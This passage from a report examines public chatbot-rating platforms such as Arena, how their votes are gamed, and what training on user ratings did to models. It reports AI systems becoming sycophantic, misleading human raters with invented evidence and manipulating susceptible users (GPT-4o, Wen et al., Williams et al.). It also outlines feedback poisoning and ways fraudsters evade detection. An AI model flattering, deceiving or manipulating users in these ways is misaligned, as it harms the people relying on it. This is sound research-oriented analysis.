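Real tastes also vary more than the example allows. Someone who honestly prefers X three times in four has a 41% chance of choosing it in at least 16 of 20 votes. A cautious fraudster who votes for X at the same rate has the same chance, so the votes alone cannot distinguish the two.

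Fraud is even harder to detect in accounts with few votes. If the platform flags only patterns that honest visitors produce less than 1% of the time, it cannot flag an account with six or fewer votes on X, since six straight votes for X would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. In Arena's early data, the average user cast fewer than three votes in total.

Chiang and colleagues tried a test of this kind on real Arena users. It measures how unusual each vote is among past votes on the same two models, then combines the results for the whole account. The test runs at five random points in a user's first 100 votes, so that users can't behave well only when they're being checked. The researchers hand-picked 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and compared them with 25 normal users.

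| Setting | Anomalous users caught | Normal users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (α = 0.1) | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Loose (α = 0.3) | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Chiang and colleagues called the method effective and cited a 90% true positive rate. That figure matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous at the strict setting (13 of 14), but the test caught only about half of the anomalous users. The share also depends on how common anomalous users are, and they made up half the sample. If one user in 1,000 were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.3% of flagged users would be anomalous. The sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and people who type "hi" a hundred times are easier to spot than someone trying to avoid detection.

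The Google and Berkeley team tested a detection method against attackers who try to hide. The method calculates how probable an account's whole sequence of votes would be for a normal user, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated normal users have a sequence that improbable. It worked against attackers who voted at random whenever the favoured model was absent, but attackers who followed the public leaderboard in those comparisons easily avoided it.

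The researchers' defense was to publish slightly altered scores, so that an attacker who copied them would vote differently from real visitors. Larger alterations caught more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback because people use a leaderboard to see how models rank.

Min and colleagues tested three defences, and each worked only in part:

- Suspending users who cast the same neutral vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Attackers can avoid this by varying their votes.
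- The Google and Berkeley team's test caught some more elaborate attacks. When attackers made about 20% of their votes look normal, however, detection fell to 20%, and they lost less than 15% of their gain.
- Discarding votes for a model that the scores said would probably lose still left the attacker six or seven places better off, even at the strictest setting.

The strictest setting also damages honest data. If A beats B in 75% of honest votes, this setting throws out every new vote for B and makes A look unbeatable.

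### What Arena has put in place

Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting and a check for malicious users when the Google and Berkeley team approached it in August 2024. The team reported in early 2025 that Arena was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA bot check. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena named attacks with fake accounts as a concern and promised statistical methods and optional logins.

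Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, describes no fraud checks. Secrecy is useful because an attacker who knows the thresholds can stay just below them, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy which defences are running or how well they work.

Outsiders can do some checking themselves, because Arena has published its ranking code and releases part of its data. Arena says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. But to search for fraud, outsiders need to know which votes came from the same account and when each was cast. A developer who wants to train on the votes should ask for that information and for the number of votes each check removed.

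### Fraud among paid raters

Buying ratings from a company that employs raters does not avoid the problem, because labelling firms such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI also have to deal with fraud. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that Arena competes with these firms "for the same dollar" (The Next Web, 2026).

The most detailed account concerns Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was meant to supply Google with specialists to help train its AI. Futurism, relaying internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, reported that contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning. Many spammers reportedly still got paid.

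Some raters are not who they claim to be. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in European accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform. A seller began to open an account for the investigators using another person's details. The experiment stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so it does not show whether the account would have passed. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups that offered rater accounts, about 40 of which were removed for breaking the site's rules.

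A fake expert can do more damage than an anonymous visitor because developers trust experts more. If a developer gives a doctor's vote on an answer about ibuprofen the same weight as ten visitors' votes, anyone who buys the doctor's account gets that weight too.

Some raters ask a chatbot which answer is better. Their votes may be quite accurate on easy questions, and they can pass gold questions that a chatbot can answer. But if many raters use the same chatbot, their votes share its mistakes and its bias towards certain styles, and the developer trains on the chatbot's judgements instead of the human ones it paid for. These raters will also agree with one another unusually often, which raises their scores on most quality checks. Unusually fast work and near-identical written explanations are clues that a rater is using a chatbot, although a patient cheat can vary both.

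### When false votes enter training data

An attacker who wants to move a model up a leaderboard has to shift its average over many subjects. But an attacker who wants to influence training may care about only one subject, and there may be very few honest votes on it.

Suppose a set of 5 million votes includes 200 on whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, and 180 of them favour the careful answer. A reward model that fits these votes scores the careful answer about 2.2 points higher than the alternative. If someone then adds 1,000 false votes for the answer that denies any interaction, the careful answer has only 180 of 1,200 votes, or 15%, and scores 1.7 points lower. The false votes make up only 0.02% of the data, so the average flip rate hardly changes.

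Hiding the models' names offers no protection against this attacker, who favours answers that make a particular claim, whichever model wrote them. The tests described above detect accounts that favour a particular model, so they could miss this attacker's accounts, whose votes may be spread evenly across every model on the site. A developer has a better chance of noticing these accounts by grouping the votes by subject, then checking whether a few accounts, or many new ones, supplied most of the votes on any subject.

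Research suggests that poisoned feedback is a real danger, but that its effect depends heavily on the training method. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted ratings that rewarded harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. Corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to mislead the reward model about such prompts, but the language model learned the behaviour reliably only at around 5%, which would be a very large number of votes on a big public platform. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Hilel and colleagues, is more worrying for products that learn from user signals. It found that one user's upvotes and downvotes could teach a model invented facts, which the model then repeated in other contexts. These results come from researchers' own training runs, and a company's model may be harder to influence if the company filters its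 feedback or mixes it with other data.

A platform can correct a ranking by deleting false votes and recalculating it, but a model trained on those votes needs further training, or retraining from an earlier version. Developers should therefore record which votes were used to train each model. They should also check how the votes were collected. Arena lets visitors compare two models whose names they already know, and it excludes those votes from its rankings but still collects them for research. A fan can vote for a favourite model by name without cheating, but that vote is little evidence of which answer was better.

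### Patient attackers and careless users

Attackers are most likely to succeed if they use many accounts, cast a few votes from each, and behave normally most of the time. Each precaution takes time and money, so detection works best where the possible gain is small. Someone with a stake in a contract with $514,000 in trades could have reason to be far more patient than a fan.

Honest but careless users are hard to detect because they usually cast too few votes. Suppose the better-known of two models usually wins 70% of the votes, and someone clicks at random through 20 such comparisons. A test with a 1% threshold has only about a 25% chance of flagging them, and most visitors never cast 20 votes. Uninformed users are even less likely to be flagged when their votes match the majority's. If most visitors prefer a model that is charming but often wrong about medicines, a pharmacist who keeps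 voting against it is more likely to be flagged than the visitors who believe it.

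## What happened to models trained on user ratings

Votes that get past a platform's checks can shape the models people use. Developers seldom publish which ratings they trained on or how much weight they gave them, so the public record is patchy. It consists mainly of two embarrassing episodes in April 2025, one at Meta and one at OpenAI, a live trial that Meta wrote up in detail, and laboratory experiments. Some of this evidence shows directly that ratings changed a model's behaviour, while the rest depends on timing or on what employees told journalists.

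### Llama 4 Maverick

In its announcement of the Llama 4 models, which Willison quoted, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd once Arena had collected votes on it. According to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

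Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, so anyone could read the answers voters had preferred. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own rules. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

Longer and more heavily formatted answers explain only part of the tuned version's success. Arena offers a ranking with "style control", which estimates how much voters reward features such as length and formatting and removes that effect. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the tuned Maverick dropped from second to fifth under style control. It would probably have dropped much further if length and formatting had been its only advantages. Tone, which style control did not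 cover, may explain some of its remaining advantage.

A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview excerpted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune" a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a great model that was not near the top. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

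Meta produced two versions from the same model family that Arena's voters placed 30 ranks apart, and its chief executive says that tuning made the difference. This is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to suit these voters' tastes, but much weaker evidence about what training on votes does to a model. Meta did not explain how it tuned the experimental version, and it may not have used any votes. The rankings also do not show whether the tuned version was less accurate than the released one.

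### Choosing among 27 versions

Developers can find a version that voters like by testing many. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected 5,864 Arena comparisons between January and March 2025, starting each conversation by asking the two hidden models who they were. In the run-up to the Llama 4 release, 27 unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's and ten as Google's. Models sometimes misidentify themselves (some of Arena's own experimental systems called themselves ChatGPT), but such errors are unlikely to explain the large difference between companies. The researchers found another 16 Meta models on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

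The researchers could not see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. In the simulation, testing 20 versions and publishing only the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated versions differed, and that this choice determined the result. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

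The two figures are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests. The measured scores of a set of versions vary for two reasons, and the variation combines like this:

total spread = √(true spread² + measurement error²)

With 3,000 votes per version, the measurement error is about 6.3 points. If 50 versions are equally good, only that error separates them, and the best-looking one will score about 14 points too high on average. This is close to Arena's 11. Now suppose the versions really do differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The total spread is then 21 points, and the winner will score about 47 points above the average version. (The formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is an approximation that runs high, and gives about 18 and 59 points for these two cases.)

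Only about 4 of those 47 points are luck, which fresh votes will remove. The other 43 are a real difference in how much Arena's voters like the chosen version. Arena is therefore right that luck adds little. It regards any larger gain as a substantial improvement to the model, which is correct when improvement is measured by voters' preferences. But if voters cannot tell a correct claim about drug interactions from a false one, the version they like best may not be the most accurate.

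The researchers also tried this on the live site with models from Cohere, where many of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that this gap was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though their ranges of uncertainty overlapped slightly. Both sides have a stake in this argument, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena depends on people trusting it.

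### Training on Arena conversations

The same researchers trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The versions differed only in their mix of training examples. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena users' questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The versions also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects.

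| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score barely changed. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena's kind of test and warned that developers could overfit to it, making a model better at the test but not at much else.

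Arena objected that no human voted in this experiment. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a relative gain of 112% there does not imply any particular gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers relied on earlier work in which ArenaHard's rankings correlated at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation held across ordinary models and could be weaker for a model trained on material that resembles the test.

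A second limitation, more important for anyone worried about careless raters, is that the three versions were trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), not to maximise votes. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on Arena's kind of conversation. Some of that effect is probably benign, because a model trained on questions people really ask should answer such questions better. MMLU cannot settle how much of it is benign, because it would detect a loss of exam knowledge but not an increase in confident falsehoods in open-ended answers.

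Some of the gain could also come from repeated prompts. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. That is too few for memorised answers alone to move a model up the leaderboard, but it gives an advantage to companies that receive a lot of the data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, and that large developers might be able to train on five to ten times as much as this experiment used.

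### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI partly blamed user signals for the problems with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

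OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

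A toy calculation shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has the remaining 1 − w, the frank answer's overall lead is:

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

At a weight of 30%, the frank answer still leads by 0.1, but at 40% it trails by 0.2. Under the training objective described earlier, with β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about seven. Raising the weight by ten percentage points therefore changes training from discouraging flattery to strongly encouraging it. OpenAI did not disclose its real weights, so nobody outside the company can say how close it was to such a threshold.

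The problem also got through testing. The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release checks, and it launched the update based on users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

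The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on largely the same user judgement as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter from their feedback will also do well in such a test.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees, reports that the update was one of several candidates and was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praise the user. Afterwards, OpenAI concluded in an internal review that it had given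 too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The two accounts differ on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the company mostly failed in its judgement, and a better test might not have changed the decision.

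HH also can't have been the whole problem. OpenAI replaced it with GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The thumbs signal was not added until April, so it does not explain GG's sycophancy. OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

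A December 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal suggests that the earlier sycophancy may have come from training on users' choices between answers. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a memo in which Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A longer text of the article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), says OpenAI had been using such signals since GPT-4o's development. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on which ones they chose. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

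People who worked on GPT-4o told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on Arena, where OpenAI had entered one anonymously. One employee recalled a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI kept relying on these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

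The transfer from ChatGPT to Arena makes sense, because both ask ordinary people to choose between two answers. Altman made the same connection in his memo, citing the top of Arena's leaderboard as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve. The sources recall a large gain in popularity with little gain in ability, which resembles the pattern in Cohere's experiment. But they are unnamed, and the article gives no test scores. GPT-4o was also new in other respects, so LUPO may not account for all of its popularity.

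OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. Some customers disliked the change. When the less effusive GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, enough people complained that Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version was not connecting with users.

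The most serious allegations concern mental health. The Times found nearly 50 people who had a crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued. These cases do not show that training on ratings caused the crises. Some of the people might have become ill anyway, and how much chatbots contribute is disputed. HH was the default for only a few days, while the Times described problems that continued through the spring and summer, so if user ratings played a part, it was probably through a longer series of updates.

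### Hearts at Meta

Meta's researchers published the weights, a comparison model and the results of a live trial, none of which OpenAI published. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the rating was a heart, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding on a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the product a week or two later. That correlation may exist only because people who already like a chatbot give more hearts.

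The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, along with the conversations that led up to them, to predict whether a reply would get a heart from the user. Hearts were rare, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the set. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though the user may have been satisfied with it. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with how often real users had given those versions hearts.

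Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
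|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains of 9.7% and 28% amount to only 10 and 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The researchers randomised users but calculated their margins of error as if each prompt were independent. One user may leave many hearts, so the true margins are probably wider. The 28% gain is large enough to remain statistically significant, but the 9.7% gain may not, because it would lose significance if its margin were only a tenth wider.

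Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye too often.

The goodbyes came from a correlation in the data. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is signing off, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training credited these hearts to the final reply, although users had been rewarding the conversation. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them, sometimes when nobody was leaving. With the weight at 0.1, it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". With the weight at 0.3, it answered several rounds of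 gibberish with repeated goodbyes. The researchers gave "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical ending. This is a small, harmless example of over-optimisation.

A more harmful bias was that the reward model marked down proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. Filtering unsafe examples out of the data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts, so the safety reward did not fully compensate. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

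Only the weight on hearts differed between the versions, so the trial is strong evidence that this weight caused the change in tone and the rise in hearts. The cause of the 16% drop in helpfulness is less clear. Han and colleagues point out that a model with three goals has less capacity for improving on the original two, so any third goal at the same weight might have caused some of the drop. A fourth version trained on a neutral extra reward would have shown how much. The helpfulness and safety figures are also reward-model scores, not judgements by experts or by the users in the trial.

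### Experiments where someone knew the right answer

None of these companies could tell how often their users were wrong, because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Laboratory studies can use questions that do have one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known solutions. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on human ratings.) Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, much longer than most people spend rating a chatbot's answer.

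After training, the models' answers convinced participants more often but were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had become better at presenting selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. Nobody had instructed them to mislead, but training favoured whatever won approval, and on hard questions a convincing wrong answer wins as much approval as a correct one. The models were small even for 2024, so the effect may be quite different in size in current models.

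In a study from the same year, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users rewarded harmful behaviour, such as encouragement to relapse into drug use, and the models learned to provide it. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and behaved properly with everyone else.

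Such a problem would barely change an average over all users, so a developer that tests a model on typical customers could see excellent results while the susceptible 2% get dangerous advice. The researchers also used other AI models to filter out harmful answers during training, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. No real people took part, so although the study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has learned it.

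More recent work has examined whether sycophancy originates in the ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the behaviour that was harming them. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by an overlapping team, found that the preferred answers in existing preference datasets were also more likely to spare the user's feelings.

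It doesn't take much of this to change a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, works out the condition mathematically. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. When training begins, the direction and speed of change in p depend on:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of the others)

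Since p(1 − p) is never negative, the sign of the reward gap determines whether training makes agreement more or less common. If raters' choices give agreeing answers even a slightly higher average reward, agreement becomes more common. In the earlier ibuprofen example, with β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 was enough to raise the reassuring answer from one in five to more than nine in ten. With β at 1, which holds the model closer to its starting point, it would reach only about 27%. Some models escape this effect because they almost never agree with a false belief before training, so p is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

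xAI's Grok 4.1 looks at first like a case of this happening in a commercial product. When xAI released it in November 2025, it took first place on Arena's text leaderboard, where its predecessor, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd. Over the same step, the sycophancy rate in xAI's own model cards, the safety summaries it publishes with its models, rose from 7% to 19% with extended reasoning switched on and 23% with it off. But xAI said that it had used other AI models to judge style and personality during training, and it changed much else between the two versions. Rank and sycophancy went up together, and the published figures do not show that pursuing one caused the other.

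### Which effects the ratings caused

Supporting a causal claim requires comparing models that differ in one known way. Few of these cases include such a comparison, and those that do often support a narrower claim than the one people cite them for.

| Case | Ratings involved | What the evidence shows | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hearts (Han and colleagues) | Hearts from real users | More weight on hearts produced more hearts, a warmer tone and needless goodbyes | That hearts, and not just the addition of a third goal, reduced helpfulness |
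| Cohere's training experiment | None; Arena conversations served as examples | More Arena data raised the score from an AI judge | That human voters would agree |
| Wen and colleagues | Stand-ins for human approval | People accepted more wrong answers after training | That large commercial models respond to the same degree |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs-ups | Models learned to single out susceptible users | That this happens with real users |
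| GPT-4o | Thumbs and choices between answers | The April update made the model more sycophantic | That user signals were the main cause |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Undisclosed | Voters ranked the tuned version 30 places higher | That Meta trained on votes, or that accuracy suffered |
| Grok 4.1 | Largely AI judges | Arena rank and sycophancy both rose | Any causal link between them |

OpenAI's inference about GPT-4o deserves more confidence than its place in the table might suggest. The company could examine its own training runs, and it had little reason to blame a method it wanted to keep using. Meta also found a similar effect in a controlled trial, with a different user signal and a different model.

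There is less evidence on votes from anonymous visitors to public platforms. None of these studies trained one copy of a model on such votes and another on experts' votes, then tested both on questions with known answers. A developer therefore can't tell from these studies whether a model would lose accuracy if trained on Arena votes, or how much.

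## Deciding what public ratings may be used for

Developers have to decide what to do with public votes without direct evidence of how training on them affects accuracy. They can train on the votes, mix them with other signals, use them only to compare finished models, keep the prompts and discard the votes, or not use the dataset at all.

### Five uses, from most to least trusting

Training directly on the votes makes the fullest use of them. Votes cost little to collect, cover whatever visitors ask about, and can teach a model preferences that nobody thought to put in the annotators' instructions. But the model also learns from any errors that most raters share and any fraudulent votes the platform missed, and no other signal corrects for them.

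Mixing votes with other signals provides that resistance. When Han and colleagues trained on hearts, they gave each signal its own prompts and weight. The hearts reward model scored answers to ordinary users' prompts, and the safety reward model scored answers to prompts that try to provoke harmful replies. The hearts model therefore never directly scored the replies where its bias against refusals would matter most. Safety scores fell anyway, because a single language model had to learn from both. The developer also has to weight the votes so that they contribute without outweighing the other signals, and the GPT-4o update suggests that this is easy to get wrong.

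A more cautious developer can keep votes out of training and use them only to compare finished models. Choosing one of 27 versions passes at most log₂ 27 ≈ 4.8 bits of information from the voters to the model, about as much as five yes-or-no answers, while training on a million votes can pass up to a million bits. The model can therefore pick up far fewer of voters' individual mistakes, and an attacker cannot use votes to teach it a false claim about one drug. But even a single yes-or-no answer can do a lot of harm. OpenAI's users preferred the version of GPT-4o known as HH, and releasing it made a sycophantic model ChatGPT's default.

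Developers can reduce this risk by using votes to reject versions that people plainly dislike, and choosing among the rest on other grounds. Han and colleagues similarly recommend checking their hearts model's score before a release, but only together with separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because the score mainly measures a positive tone. Developers also learn less from comparing finished models than from training. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, pointed out that a model's place on Arena's leaderboard gives little indication of what to improve.

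A developer who keeps only the prompts gets realistic questions without the raters' mistakes, but someone else then has to judge the answers. An expert who takes four minutes per comparison would need about 670 hours to judge 10,000 comparisons, which would cost $40,000 to $133,000 at $60 to $200 an hour. The prompts also reflect the interests of people who visit a website to try out chatbots. Surge AI complains that many are idle curiosities, such as a request for a poem about a toaster in the voice of a pirate.

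A developer that ignores public ratings altogether prevents fraudulent and careless voters from influencing its model through them. But it still needs some idea of what a good answer is, and paid annotators tend to make the same mistakes as one another, as do AI judges. It may also discover only after a release that users dislike a change, as OpenAI did with the less effusive GPT-5.

### The case against public votes

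Surge AI quotes Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, as saying that many ratings on LMArena are "blatantly wrong", and that they either are "basically fraudulent" or come from people "whose ratings you should be optimizing against".

Fraud and ignorance need different responses. A developer can delete fraudulent votes if it can find them. Optimising against a rater means treating their approval as evidence that an answer is bad, which helps only if the rater picks the worse answer more than half the time. On Search Arena, visitors agreed with experts in 68% of the comparisons that had a winner, so optimising against all visitors would probably make a model worse. Gwern could still be right about particular raters or subjects.

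Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a remark that Surge also quotes that teams focusing on Arena scores were getting "better LM Arena models, whatever that is" rather than better models overall. His criticism applies as much to choosing a model version by its Arena score as to training on votes.

Karpathy suggested OpenRouter as another source of rankings, an idea Willison (2025) discussed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. OpenRouter lets companies switch easily between models and publishes how much its customers use each one. Those customers have real work to do and bear the consequences of a bad choice, so they have a reason to choose carefully. Willison noted that one very large customer could distort the ranking by switching models. Usage also reflects both price and quality. It could replace votes on a leaderboard but not in training, because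 it doesn't show whether any single answer was good.

Surge argues that a vote records what someone likes at a glance, when what matters is whether they will still be glad of the answer a month later. In one example, an Arena user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. A confident plan with tables and sample portfolios beat an answer pointing out that this would take a ten-million-fold return and was impossible. On Surge's leaderboard, experts grade answers to questions from their own past, and they often know how things turned out. This is a good way to catch advice that sounds better than it is, but it covers only the kinds of problems that Surge's experts have had.

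Surge makes money if developers conclude that free votes are worthless and pay for expert ratings. Neither Gwern nor Karpathy is known to sell ratings.

### The case for them

Arena argues that because its votes come from real people asking new questions, a model cannot gain much on the leaderboard without improving in ways those people notice. It regards helping developers find the best version of their model as a service to everyone. The podcast and newsletter Latent Space made the same case, calling Arena's method "messy and subjective" and saying that this was the point, because it captures what people care about when they use AI.

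Standard exams do miss much of that. Contrary Research, which writes about start-ups for investors, notes that tests such as MMLU rarely reflect how people use these systems. It cites a 2024 Scale AI report in which 72% of enterprises developing AI said they ran their own evaluations. That figure also reflects poorly on Arena, since a company that trusted a public leaderboard would have less need for its own tests.

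Arena's commercial interest is at least as strong as Surge's. It sells evaluations to developers and competes with the labelling firms for the developers' money. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke observes that Arena also depends on developers for early access to new models, which gives it a reason not to accuse any of them of cheating.

Han and colleagues at Meta make a different argument. They say that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so training on their judgements satisfies the researchers' idea of a good answer, while everyday users may have other goals and values. This is a fair objection to relying on experts alone, but people can't work out from their goals and values whether two drugs interact. Meta also has a stake in using public ratings, because it earns more when people keep coming back to its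 products.

The argument supports listening to a product's own users, who are a different group from Arena's visitors. In the interview that Willison (2025) excerpted, Mark Zuckerberg said benchmarks like Arena often test things that are "not actually what any normal person does in your product". He wanted Meta to rely on what its users say they want and what their behaviour reveals. The GPT-4o update shows that relying on a product's own users is also risky.

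### Arena and independent indexes in autumn 2026

If Karpathy's complaint still holds, the models ranked highest on Arena should do less well on tests that don't depend on public taste. There was some sign of this in April 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison preferred for his daily work, ranked 20th on Arena. Goedecke suggested that someone comparing two answers for the sake of it may be swayed by length and friendliness, while someone trying to fix a bug soon settles on whichever model fixes it.

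Claude models no longer do badly on Arena. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed Claude models in all of the top three places in early September. Arena's voters may have become better judges of such models, Arena's scoring may have changed, or Anthropic may have made its models more appealing to voters. We cannot tell which from the rankings alone.

By 22 November the order had changed again. Google models held the top three places, led by Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 (Arena, 2026).

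The gap between first and eighth place on Arena is smaller than it sounds. A difference of 400 points on Arena's scale means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 25 points gives this chance of winning a vote:

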